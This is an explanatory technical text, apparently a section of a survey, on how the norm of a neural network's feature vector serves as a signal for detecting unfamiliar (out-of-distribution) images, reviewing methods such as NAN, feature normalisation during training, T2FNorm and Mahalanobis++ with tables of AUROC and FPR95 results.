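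Research on transformers, the design behind most language models, gives some support for counting active units. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of learned concepts, most of them inactive for any one input. Unusual inputs tend to activate more of these concepts. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) measures sparsity in language models by the average absolute activation, which is the L1 norm divided by the total number of units. A state that is sparser in this sense has a shorter vector but need not have fewer active units, so despite the paper's title, its result is closer to the usual pattern for the plain norm than to a contradiction of NAN.

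### The ablation, and where the gain comes from

Park and colleagues compared NAN with the plain L1 norm to measure the effect of the division. On ImageNet, the plain norm had an AUROC of 57.99% and an FPR95 of 95.22%, hardly better than guessing, while NAN had an AUROC of 92.32% and an FPR95 of 31.59%. On CIFAR-10, the plain norm already had an AUROC of 92.40%, and NAN had 94.90%.

These figures come from the hidden layer of a projection head. Ordinary classifiers have no such head, but contrastive training, which teaches a network to give related images similar vectors, commonly adds one. The appendix also includes results for the ordinary feature vector. All figures below are percentages.

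| Training data | Layer | AUROC, plain norm | AUROC, NAN | FPR95, plain norm | FPR95, NAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary feature vector | 93.3 | 93.6 | 40.4 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | projection head | 92.4 | 94.9 | 43.0 | 30.1 |
| ImageNet | ordinary feature vector | 87.1 | 86.3 | 44.7 | 46.6 |
| ImageNet | projection head | 58.0 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 31.6 |

For the ordinary feature vector, the division made little difference on CIFAR-10 and slightly worsened detection on ImageNet. Park and colleagues suggest that averaging each grid of the last feature map makes it hard for the network to switch a unit off. The average of a grid of ReLU outputs is zero only if every position is zero, so even a trace of a pattern usually makes the unit count as active. The large ImageNet gain is therefore stronger evidence about projection heads than about ordinary classifiers.

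The count of active units also accounts for most of that gain. Scoring images by the count alone, with fewer active units meaning more familiar, gave an average AUROC of 91.5% and an FPR95 of 33.1% on the same four sets of unfamiliar images. Including the L1 norm raised the AUROC by only 0.8 points and lowered the FPR95 by only 1.5.

According to the theorem, the norm should behave like the confidence of a classifier, but in this network it was almost useless as a detector, while the softmax confidence of a class layer trained on top of the same network had an AUROC of 86.9%. Either the signs did not align in the head, or the hidden classifier gave unfamiliar images high confidence. Park and colleagues tested the hidden classifier directly as a detector on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, so their results do not show which explanation is right.

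### How NAN compares with other detectors

With the projection head, NAN was competitive with other detectors of its time. Its average FPR95 on ImageNet was 31.6%, lower than the 39.6% for the energy score and the 44.4% for KNN, which measures the distance to nearby training images in feature space. But on textures, NAN wrongly accepted 43.5% of images, compared with 11.6% for SSD, a distance measure based on clusters of training images. Park and colleagues attribute NAN's weakness on textures to its being a form of confidence, which can be high far from the training data.

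They also tested NAN on harder sets of unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-O, which contains photographs chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers, its AUROC was 69.7% and its FPR95 was 88.0%. On a set of unfamiliar species, the figures were 80.1% and 64.6%. The low FPR95 in the ablation therefore depends heavily on which four test sets were used.

Dividing a distance by NAN often gave better results than either measure alone. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with CIDER, a method designed for distance-based detectors, the average FPR95 was 30.4% for NAN, 18.5% for KNN and 11.7% for the combination. NAN accepted 73.8% of the house-number images in that test, while KNN accepted 4.4%.

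NAN needs no class labels, so it can also work when only unlabelled images are available. With an ImageNet network trained without labels, its average FPR95 was 51.1%, compared with 65.0% for KNN. In another test, Park and colleagues trained on images from a single CIFAR-10 class and treated the other nine as unfamiliar. NAN's average AUROC was 93.7%, close to the 94.3% of CSI, a more complicated method that also needs a stored bank of training images.

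Park and colleagues name two limits of NAN. Because it is a form of classifier output, it may inherit the weaknesses of other classifier-based detectors, and it works best in networks with a projection head. Vision transformers also need such a head because they end with layer normalisation, which can remove the information in the norm. Park and colleagues therefore added a projection head to a vision transformer and trained only the head. NAN's AUROC was then 85.6%, compared with 63.8% for the plain norm and 85.9% for KNN on the original output.

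### Tests in 2025 and 2026

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) argue that these observations about the norm came mostly from simple networks and very long training, and do not hold in general. This criticism applies more to the CIFAR-10 detection tests, where training lasted 800 passes through the data, than to the ImageNet results.

In a medical test, NAN showed a different weakness, detecting unfamiliar objects less well when their colour differed from a lesion's. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without ink marks or colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors on photographs that contained these objects. NAN detected red ink, which resembles the colour of a lesion, with an AUROC of about 76%. For green, purple and black ink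 its AUROC was 48.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Averaged over ink and colour charts, NAN lost 15.8 points when the colour differed from a lesion's, the largest drop of all the methods.

This does not look like the behaviour of a confidence score. The 13 confidence-based methods lost only 1.5 points on average, and all of them detected the green, purple and black ink better than NAN did, with AUROCs between 59.5% and 74.5%. The direction of the effect is also surprising, since lesion-coloured ink might be expected to activate lesion features and look more familiar. Anthony and colleagues suggest that many feature-based detectors give little weight to directions in which familiar images vary a lot, and that colour differences lie mostly along those directions. Randomly changing the colours of the training images raised NAN's AUROC on the dissimilar ink to 64.4%, but strong changes lowered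 the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points. NAN may have been at a disadvantage because an ordinary ResNet-18 has no projection head.

*Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) tested whether NAN marks known objects or objects of any kind in object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture. The study applied NAN to a detector trained on 80 types of object and compared the scores of known objects, unknown objects and background, using a distance that is zero when two groups have identical scores. With confidence, unknown objects were 0.13 from the background and 0.41 from known objects. With NAN, they were 0.20 from the background and 0.17 from known objects, so slightly closer to known objects.

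A high NAN in this detector thus indicated that a box contained some object, whether or not the network had learned it. That is useful for a car that must avoid fallen cargo, but it does not separate unfamiliar objects from familiar ones. NAN was also high for tiny fragments and for boxes along the edges of the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined it with confidence and the size and position of the box. The combined system found 39.2% of the unknown objects, compared with 37.4% without NAN.

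## Networks trained on normalised features, whose norm is read afterwards

Dividing each feature vector by its norm during training makes the loss depend only on the vector's direction, which is why Ranjan and colleagues did it for faces. The network still computes the undivided vector first, so its norm is available at test time. In several experiments, this norm separated familiar from unfamiliar images much better than the feature norm of an ordinarily trained network did, even though the loss did not depend on it.

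### How a loss that ignores length can lengthen the vector

If the loss depends only on the direction of the feature vector f, doubling f leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore has no slope along f, and its gradient g is perpendicular to f. A gradient step with learning rate η replaces f with f − ηg, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the new length:

‖f − ηg‖² = ‖f‖² + η²‖g‖²

Every step lengthens the vector unless the gradient is zero. *NormFace*, a 2017 paper on face verification, first identified this growth.

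The gradient also shrinks as the vector grows. If the loss is minus the cosine of the angle φ between f and a target direction, the gradient has length:

‖g‖ = sin φ / ‖f‖

Suppose f is (2, 0), the target direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the learning rate is 2.5. The first step moves f to (2, 1), and the second moves it half as far.

| Step | Norm before | Angle to target | Gradient length | Step length | Squared norm after |
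|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 53.1° | 0.40 | 1.00 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 26.6° | 0.20 | 0.50 | 5 + 0.25 = 5.25 |

If f were (20, 0) instead, the first step would have length 0.1 and would turn the vector by 0.3 degrees, compared with 26.6 degrees for the shorter vector. In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov and colleagues prove more generally that when training pulls together two vectors of equal norm, one step raises their cosine similarity by at most 2η sin²φ / ‖f‖², so tripling the norm cuts this limit to a ninth.

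The growth also depends on the step size. Ten steps at a learning rate of 0.25 would turn the vector (2, 0) almost as far as one step at 2.5, but they would add less than 0.1 to its squared norm instead of 1. *PACE* (2026) describes cosine training as having no first-order gradient along the vector. The final length therefore depends on the training settings as well as the image.

In a real network, the optimiser moves the feature vectors indirectly, by changing weights that all the images share. Suppose a second image has the vector (0, 2) and its own step is (−1, 0), which is perpendicular to that vector. If the shared weights pass half of this step on to the first image, the first image's vector shrinks from (2, 0) to (1.5, 0). Weight decay also shortens vectors. Draganov and colleagues found that norms could fall even without weight decay during training with SimSiam, one of the label-free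 methods mentioned earlier, and they attribute this to the shared weights. The derivation therefore describes a tendency that other effects can outweigh.

It also leaves out unfamiliar images, which the network never trains on. To account for these, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2024), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, draw on the idea that weight updates mostly strengthen features that many training images share. A new image with those features would then get a long vector, and an image without them a short one. This is close to Dietterich and Guyer's account of missing features.

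Earlier researchers mostly treated the varying norms as a training problem. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (2018) points out that normalisation gives faces with short feature vectors much larger gradients, so poor-quality images have more influence on training. But the gradient can become extremely large when the norm is very small. *Deep Metric Learning with Spherical Embedding* (2020) adds that widely varying norms make training unstable and slow, because some vectors turn much further than others at each step.

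### Two extra lines of code

Haas and colleagues used the varying norms instead. They added two lines of code to an ordinary classifier, one to record the feature norm and one to normalise the vector before the last layer. After training, the recorded norm is the familiarity score.

They explain the benefit through neural collapse, a pattern that appears when a network trains for a long time with cross-entropy. The feature vectors of each class gather around a single point, and the class averages settle at equal lengths and equal angles to one another. If all training images have nearly the same norm, the norm holds little information about any one of them. Normalisation makes the lengths equal automatically, so the original norms can vary. As this account predicts, the spread of the norms narrowed during ordinary training and widened during training with normalisation.

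The table gives the norm's AUROC, in percent, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 without and with normalisation, followed by their classification accuracy.

| Network | House numbers | CIFAR-100 images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 82.4 → 95.8 | 84.4 → 88.4 | 92.4 → 92.0 |
| ResNet18 | 77.8 → 97.4 | 81.0 → 88.7 | 93.7 → 92.6 |
| ResNet50 | 85.8 → 98.6 | 77.7 → 90.4 | 93.8 → 94.1 |
| Compact transformer | 62.2 → 92.0 | 70.9 → 89.7 | 96.4 → 96.4 |
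| ConvNeXt | 82.1 → 88.4 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 88.2 → 89.2 |

The normalised ResNets also needed fewer passes through the training data, 60 for ResNet18 and 100 for ResNet50, compared with 350 for the ordinary versions. For comparison, Haas and colleagues list an AUROC of 74.5% for FeatureNorm on the harder CIFAR-100 images, with an ordinary ResNet18. Normalised training therefore seems to help more with near-OOD images than choosing a better block does. Even so, the best network in the table, ResNet50, wrongly accepted 49.3% of the CIFAR-100 images at the usual threshold.

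Park and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 showed that the norm is not always this weak a signal after ordinary training. How much normalisation adds therefore depends on how informative the norm would be without it.

Results also varied between training runs. Haas and colleagues trained 15 copies of the normalised ResNet18 that differed only in their random starting weights. On house numbers, the AUROC ranged from 96.3% to 98.6%, but the FPR95 ranged from 6.9% to 23.5%. On CIFAR-100 images, the FPR95 varied less, from 52.1% to 57.6%. One network could therefore miss more than three times as many house numbers as another trained with the same code.

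More training did not reliably improve detection. When the normalised ResNet50 trained for 350 passes instead of 100, its FPR95 on house numbers rose from 7.8% to 24.8%, although its accuracy improved slightly. An engineer with no unfamiliar images to test on could not have told from the accuracy that detection was getting worse.

### Does the norm record how far a vector has moved?

If perpendicular steps lengthen the feature vectors, the longest ones should have moved the most during training. Haas and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 training images into four groups by final norm and added up the squared changes in their feature vectors from one pass to the next. The group with the largest norms changed the most. In an ordinary network trained for 350 passes, all the groups changed by about the same amount.

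This fits the derivation but is weak evidence for it. A vector that starts short and ends long must have moved at least the distance between those two points, whatever lengthened it. Turning a long vector by a given angle also changes it more than turning a short one by the same angle. Measuring only changes in direction would avoid both problems.

When Haas and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 test images into 125 groups by norm, accuracy also rose almost steadily as the norm increased. The trend was much noisier in the ordinary network, especially at small norms.

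Confidence worked nearly as well as the norm once Haas and colleagues calculated it from the unnormalised feature vectors, scaled down by a constant to stop the softmax from saturating. On ResNet18, confidence had an AUROC of 96.8% for house numbers, against 97.4% for the norm, and both scored 88.7% for CIFAR-100. The two measures agreed almost perfectly, as Park and colleagues' theory would suggest. The norm is more practical, because calculating confidence this way required tuning the constant on the test data.

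### Where normalisation did not help

Haas and colleagues concede that the link between common features, weight updates and norms "is not guaranteed for all models or datasets". They list model capacity, dataset complexity, batch size and uneven class sizes among the possible influences, and leave the exact cause of the pattern to later work. They do not claim the best detection results.

Normalisation partly failed in the paper's own tests. With ResNet18 trained on TinyImageNet, it raised the norm's AUROC on house numbers from 65.7% to 85.4%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100 images from 63.5% to 62.0% and reduced classification accuracy from 46.5% to 39.9%. ResNet50 showed the same pattern with a smaller loss of accuracy. These networks trained for only 60 epochs, so longer training might have changed the result.

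Training on German traffic signs gave the opposite result. The feature norm of an ordinary ResNet18 detected house numbers no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 50.5%, while training on normalised features raised the AUROC to 95.6%. For CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC rose from 45.7% to 93.6%.

Haas and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many classes or difficult data may never reach equal norms. In that case, ordinary training would leave more information in the norm, and normalisation would add less.

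### T2FNorm separates the norm's contribution from the direction's

In *T2FNorm* (2024), Regmi, Panthi and colleagues proposed nearly the same change to training at about the same time, but they used the norm indirectly. They normalise each vector and multiply it by 10, both in training and when classifying an image. To judge familiarity, they multiply the unnormalised vector by 10 and compute an ordinary score such as the softmax confidence.

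In a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10, familiar images had an average norm of 0.90 and unfamiliar images 0.15. Multiplying by 10 gives norms of 9 and 1.5. In the three-class example at the start, with cosines of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, a norm of 9 gives a confidence of 0.99 and a norm of 1.5 gives 0.59. With normalisation left on, both vectors would have a norm of 10, which gives a confidence of 0.997.

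The table shows how much each training method separated the average norms. LogitNorm, by Wei and colleagues, normalises the logits instead of the features. The last two columns give the average FPR95, in percent, of the softmax confidence over nine sets of unfamiliar images.

| Training | Familiar norm | Unfamiliar norm | Ratio | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 | 53.4 | 78.9 |
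| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 | 22.1 | 72.6 |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 | 19.7 | 68.2 |

When Regmi and colleagues left normalisation on while scoring the CIFAR-10 network, its FPR95 rose from 19.7% to 48.7%. That is only slightly better than the 53.4% for ordinary training, so most of the improvement came from the norm rather than better directions. Accuracy barely changed, from 94.8% to 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.0% to 76.4% on CIFAR-100.

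The norms were fairly stable over five training runs, and the ratio of 6.01 varied by only about 0.18. The method's gain was large with ten classes but modest with the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, where it still accepted two thirds of the unfamiliar images.

Normalisation made the norms much larger in Haas and colleagues' networks but much smaller in Regmi and colleagues', so growth from perpendicular steps cannot fully explain its effect. Regmi and colleagues' multiplication by 10 or a difference in weight decay might account for the disagreement. In both studies, though, the gap in norm between familiar and unfamiliar images widened relative to their average norm, and detection depends on this relative gap.

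Regmi and colleagues, like Dietterich and Guyer, attribute the gap to missing features, which leave the feature vectors of unfamiliar images shorter than the fixed length used in training.

### Rejecting non-faces, and dividing the norm by a distance

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reliable Face Recognition* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), by a different team from FeatureNorm's, describes an earlier detector of this kind. It deals with pictures that a face detector passes on by mistake, such as a patch of rough texture that a recogniser might confidently match to an old man's face. The method combines the L2 norm with a prediction of the network's uncertainty, which it gets by adding a branch and modifying the softmax loss. It filters out non-faces and poor-quality faces without labelled examples of either.

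A short feature vector can indicate either a non-face, which is unfamiliar, or a blurred face, which is only poor in quality. This ambiguity does not matter here because a recogniser should reject both. The method also uses a second signal, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from the norm.

Noh, Jeong and Lee, in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss* (2023), combine the norm with a distance. They normalise both the features and the class weights in training, so the logits are cosines multiplied by a constant. Their score is:

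score = ‖f‖ / MD

MD is the product of Mahalanobis distances at several blocks of the network. A familiar image should have a large norm and small distances, and therefore a high score. At the last block, the distance is computed using normalised features. Müller and Hein later applied this step to networks already trained in the ordinary way.

Noh and colleagues' theoretical argument for the norm is loose. A cosine is a fraction with the feature norm in the denominator, and the probability of a class, given that the image is familiar, is a fraction with the probability of familiarity in the denominator. They infer that the two denominators are proportional, but equal fractions can have unrelated denominators, as 6/3 and 10/5 do.

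Their experiment is more persuasive. They blended CIFAR-10 photographs with images of house numbers in varying proportions, and the norm tended to fall as the house number's share rose. Blending also produces unnatural pictures, which could lower the norm by itself, but that would not explain why the unblended images of house numbers had the smallest norms.

The combined score had an average FPR95 of 1.5% over six sets of unfamiliar images with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, and 9.0% with one trained on CIFAR-100. Neither average includes the other CIFAR set, the near-OOD test that was difficult for Haas and colleagues' networks. The main comparison reports only the combined score, so it does not show how much the norm improves on the distances alone.

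In a test with 30 ImageNet classes, Noh and colleagues kept only the last block's distance, because the other blocks' distances had done little better than guessing on rotated training images. Its AUROC ranged from 80.4% on food to 96.2% on pets. CSI scored 87.0% on food and 96.9% on pets.

Noh and colleagues' method also works on a classifier already trained with ordinary softmax. They retrained the last block and classifier of such a network with the cosine loss for 20 epochs. The AUROC for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images was 99.45%, about the same as after full training, while accuracy dropped by one percentage point.

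### Norms in networks that learn without labels

Self-supervised networks often use a loss that depends only on the direction of the feature vectors. SimCLR and SimSiam, for example, train the network to give altered copies of a photograph vectors with a high cosine similarity. SimCLR, but not SimSiam, also pushes the vectors of different photographs apart.

Draganov and colleagues argue that the norm tracks how often a network has seen similar data, because frequent features receive more updates. To test this, they generated points from four classes and trained a small network to bring points of the same class together. When the first class supplied about half of the data, the second a quarter and so on, the more common classes ended up with longer vectors. When the classes were equally common, vectors in crowded directions also tended to be longer than isolated ones.

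This is the most direct evidence for the frequency explanation, but it comes from a two-layer network and artificial points. With real photographs, Draganov and colleagues found shorter vectors for images from another dataset, but they did not separate the effect of rarity from that of other differences between the datasets.

If frequency does determine the norm, a detector would treat rare known classes as partly unfamiliar. A medical network trained on thousands of healthy scans and 20 scans of a rare disease might produce short vectors for scans of that disease. A threshold set to accept 95% of all familiar scans could then reject most of the diseased ones.

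Draganov and colleagues also grouped images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet by norm, and classified each image by the labels of the images whose features were closest to its own in direction. Accuracy rose steadily with the norm for both SimCLR and SimSiam. Because the classifier ignored the norm, features with larger norms must have had more reliable directions, as Ranjan and colleagues had found for faces.

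Two further comparisons used human judgements. In one dataset, several people had labelled each training image, and their consensus label was more often correct for images with larger norms. In the other, about 50 people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image, and they agreed more on images with larger norms. The networks had not been trained on any of these labels.

The norm's agreement with people has at least two possible causes. People disagree about images that are blurred or ambiguous, and such images may also be rare in the training set, so the norm could reflect either property. Because the results are averages over groups of images with similar norms, they do not show how well the norm predicts disagreement about a single image.

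### Letting rare images learn faster

The norm carries a signal, but large norms also slow training, because long vectors change direction slowly. Draganov and colleagues divided all the initial weights by a constant, which shortened the vectors from the start. With SimSiam on the ImageNet subset, this raised accuracy after 500 passes through the data from 62.0% to 67.2%. The gain was larger when class sizes were very uneven. On a version of CIFAR-10 with uneven classes, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 61.7%.

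They also tried multiplying each image's gradient by its norm, which cancels the division by ‖f‖ in the formula above. This raised SimCLR's accuracy on an uneven CIFAR-100 from 24.3% to 29.1%, but training failed on the ImageNet subset and with methods such as SimSiam. The successes support the claim that large norms slow learning, but the experiments did not test whether the norm is still a good familiarity score after these changes.

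### Uses of the norm in 2025 and 2026

The image-and-text model CLIP also learns from cosine similarities. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) reports that an image's norm is larger when similar images are more common. It compares the norm with another measure of rarity, the distance from the average direction of all images. The correlation was negative in all four cases, as expected, but it ranged from −0.05 to −0.73, so the two measures can be almost unrelated.

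*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (2026) lists the norm among existing ways to estimate the uncertainty in a vision-language model's vectors. It describes the norm as a single number related to density, meaning how much similar data was in the training set. *When Features Become Instances* (2026) applies Draganov and colleagues' idea to choosing which variables in a dataset to keep when there are no labels. It treats each variable like an image and uses the norm of its vector as a sign of importance.

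Other researchers prefer to train the norm directly. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) examines systems that match queries with documents, and notes that cosine similarity assumes the norm is irrelevant to the task. The dot product lets the network learn a useful norm. *PACE* starts training with cosine similarity and then switches to the dot product. With the dot product, the norm affects the loss, so its meaning depends on the matching task and it may no longer measure familiarity.

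## Large ImageNet classifiers in which unfamiliar images have larger norms

In many large ImageNet classifiers, photographs of unfamiliar objects tend to have longer feature vectors than photographs of objects the network learned. Müller and Hein found this when they plotted feature norms for a range of publicly available classifiers, some pretrained on a larger image collection and some not. Their unfamiliar photographs came from NINCO, a test set whose creators removed any image showing an ImageNet class. The long vectors therefore can't be explained by hidden ImageNet objects, which Yu and colleagues found in some of their own high-scoring "unfamiliar" images.

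Images of noise or a single colour, however, had fairly short vectors in most of the networks, probably because an image with so little variation activates few features. Suppose the typical norms are 20 for noise, 30 for ImageNet photographs and 35 for new objects. A detector that rejects norms below 25 would catch the noise but accept the new objects, while one that rejects norms above 33 would do the opposite.

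The reversal has many exceptions. In SwinV2-B, a transformer that Müller and Hein studied closely, a large share of the NINCO images had comparatively short vectors. The usual order, with larger norms for familiar images, held in the CIFAR networks of *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*. It also held for the ordinary feature vectors of Park and colleagues' ImageNet network when it was tested on other photographs.

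One possible cause is that large networks have features for far more than their 1,000 classes. Many of the pretrained networks were first trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, so their features may already represent objects outside the final classifier's classes. But the reversal also appeared without pretraining, so pretraining cannot be the whole explanation.

### One architecture, several norm distributions

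A network's training can change its feature norms even if its design stays the same. Müller and Hein compared four versions of ViT-B16, a vision transformer that divides each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The norms varied widely both between and within classes in three versions, but varied little in the fourth. That version was trained with augreg, a carefully tuned combination of altered training images and regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely.

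One of the other three, augreg2, started from the same pretrained network as the augreg version and differed only in its final training on ImageNet, which used a different learning rate and different image alterations. It was slightly more accurate (85.1% against 84.5%), but its norms varied much more. A network's architecture, pretraining data and accuracy are therefore not enough to predict how its norms will behave. Müller and Hein leave open why the augreg recipe keeps the norms so even.

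### How the Mahalanobis distance uses length

These differences matter for detectors that use the whole feature vector, such as the Mahalanobis distance. To set it up, an engineer averages the training vectors of each class to get a class mean μ. A single covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, records how much the vectors vary around their class means and which features vary together. The distance from a feature vector f to a class mean is:

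d(f, μ) = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The detector measures an image's distance to the nearest class mean and rejects the image if that distance is too large. If the features vary independently, the formula divides the squared difference in each feature by that feature's variance and adds up the results.

Suppose a class mean is (10, 0), and the two features have variances of 25 and 1. The detector gives the vector (10, 3) a distance of 9/1 = 9. It gives the origin a distance of only 100/25 = 4, even though the origin's Euclidean distance from the mean is 10 and the other vector's is 3. The detector scores a vector of length zero as fairly normal because the class's vectors vary so much in length.

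The effect can be stronger with many features. Because the training vectors also determine Σ, their average distance to their own class means always equals the number of features, which is 1,024 for SwinV2-B. A typical photograph reaches this total through small deviations in many directions, but a zero vector has no such deviations, and its distance depends only on the class mean. If that distance were 400, the zero vector would count as more typical of the class than most of the class's own photographs.

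The method assumes that each class's vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, with the same spread for every class. Müller and Hein prove that the norms should then vary little. For example, a vector of 1,024 independent standard Gaussian numbers nearly always has a length between 30 and 34. The norms in SwinV2-B were far more spread out, and their averages differed between classes, so one shared matrix cannot fit all these classes well.

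### Halving and doubling the vectors

To isolate the effect of length, Müller and Hein multiplied the SwinV2-B feature vectors of all NINCO images by a constant, leaving their directions and the ImageNet vectors unchanged. The detector wrongly accepted 58.2% of these unfamiliar images at their original length, all of them at half that length, and none at twice that length. It accepted all of them even when the constant was zero, which made every NINCO feature vector the zero vector.

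The formula explains this. If the constant is α and the nearest class stays the same, the distance becomes:

d(αf, μ) = α² · fᵀΣ⁻¹f − 2α · μᵀΣ⁻¹f + μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

Suppose the three products, in order, are 1,400, 300 and 400, and the detector accepts distances up to 1,500.

| α | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | accept |
| 0.5 | 450 | accept |
| 1 | 1,200 | accept |
| 2 | 4,800 | reject |

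The first term grows with the square of the vector's length, so it dominates for long vectors. For short vectors, only the distance from the class mean to the origin remains.

The same dependence appeared in ordinary test images. In SwinV2-B, ConvNeXt and a ViT pretrained with CLIP, images with longer vectors had larger distances, whether or not the images were familiar. The augreg ViT showed no such correlation. Long vectors therefore help this detector recognize many new objects as unfamiliar, and the unfamiliar images it misses mostly have short vectors.

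These include some images that should be easy to reject. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with synthetic images such as noise and plain colours, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. The detector failed 5 tests with ConvNeXtV2, 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with the CLIP-pretrained ViT.

### Discarding the norm in 44 classifiers

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its norm before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the distances. Unlike the methods that normalise features during training, it doesn't require retraining the network. With this change, the detector passed all 17 synthetic tests on each of the three networks.

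They then compared the two versions on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of unfamiliar images. The table gives the FPR95, in percent, before and after normalisation.

| Network | Average of five sets | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained | 41.6 → 26.7 | 58.2 → 31.3 |
| ViT-B16, CLIP-pretrained | 43.2 → 28.1 | 57.2 → 35.8 |
| ViT-B16, augreg2 | 54.2 → 38.2 | 69.8 → 45.9 |
| ViT-B16, augreg | 25.7 → 28.3 | 31.3 → 35.7 |
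| ViT-L16, augreg | 21.0 → 23.9 | 24.2 → 28.9 |
| ResNet50 | 49.5 → 52.0 | 69.9 → 61.0 |
| ResNet50, contrastive training | 95.5 → 44.5 | 98.3 → 59.6 |
| Mean of all 44 | 42.5 → 34.9 | 53.8 → 42.9 |

Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 for 41 of the 44 networks, all except ResNet50 and two augreg ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The mean improvement was 7.6 points, but it would be about 6.6 without the contrastively trained ResNet50, which improved far more than any other network. Normalisation also improved the detector on all eight CIFAR-100 networks that Müller and Hein tested, lowering their average FPR95 from 52.5% to 44.1%.

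Normalisation also spread the detector's errors on familiar images across more classes. With SwinV2-B, the 5% of ImageNet test images that the detector rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 afterwards. The rejections were still concentrated in some classes. With 50 test images per class, rejecting 5% of all the images at random would affect about 920 classes.

A related score, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the average of all training images from the distance to the nearest class average. Its mean FPR95 fell less, from 41.8% to 38.9%. The subtraction may already cancel part of the norm's effect, since a long vector tends to be far from both averages.

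The results show that the norm often makes the Mahalanobis distance less reliable, but it may still contain information about familiarity. Müller and Hein's comparison includes no detector that uses the norm alone. In ResNet50, the norm seems to have been useful for some images. Discarding it lowered the FPR95 on the two near-OOD sets from 75.5% to 65.4%, but raised it on the three far-OOD sets from 32.2% to 43.0%. ResNet101 showed the same pattern, with a smaller increase on the far-OOD sets.

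A detector can also keep the norm as a separate signal, as Noh and colleagues' score does.

### Discarding only part of the norm

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tested settings between keeping the norm and removing it. They divide each vector by a power of its norm:

f′ = f / ‖f‖^β, which has length ‖f‖^(1−β)

Setting β to 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives every vector a norm of 1. The table shows how other values of β change two vectors with norms of 16 and 25.

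| β | New length of the first | New length of the second |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 64 | 125 |
| 0 | 16 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A negative β exaggerates differences in norm, and a β above 1 reverses their order. Janiak and colleagues tried values from −2 to 2 and found that the best β varied widely between networks and sets of unfamiliar images. In some cases the best β was negative, so the detector worked better with the differences in norm enlarged.

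Janiak and colleagues choose β using only the familiar vectors. They measure the number of directions in which neighbouring vectors differ, and how steeply the variation within classes falls from the most variable direction to the least. They then multiply the two and look for the value of β at which the product reaches a local maximum or minimum.

Over twelve transformers, the average FPR95 was 37.2% with the norm, 36.0% without it and 35.3% with the chosen β. For a large ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, it was 25.3% with the norm, 28.2% without it and 25.3% with the chosen β. Choosing β thus avoided the 2.9-point loss that complete normalisation caused in the ViT. On average, though, it improved on complete normalisation by only 0.7 points, and complete normalisation improved on keeping the norm by 1.2 points, much less than in Müller and Hein's study. How much the norm harms the detector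 therefore depends heavily on which networks a study includes.

### A density model that also improved without the norm

Normalisation helped a quite different detector too. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, trained a second network to estimate how common each feature vector is among familiar images. It does not assume one Gaussian per class. A normalising flow is a reversible network that transforms complicated data into a simple bell-shaped distribution (its name has nothing to do with dividing by the norm). For a flow g that maps a feature vector f to g(f), the estimated density is:

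p(f) = q(g(f)) · |det(∂g/∂f)|

Here q is the density of the simple distribution, and the last factor corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around f. For example, if f is a single number and g halves it, the density at f = 2 is the bell curve's height at 1 (0.242) times 0.5, or 0.121. The detector rejects images whose density is too low.

Cook and colleagues argue that a flow trained on unnormalised vectors can give an image a low density because its vector has an unusual length, even when its content is ordinary. For example, a perfect picture of a cat may have an exceptionally long vector, of a length rare in the flow's training data. The table shows the AUROC, in percent, before and after they normalised the vectors.

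| Training data and network | Unfamiliar images | Before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | House numbers | 85.6 → 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 57.7 → 85.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | Textures | 87.0 → 98.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | iNaturalist | 49.8 → 81.8 |
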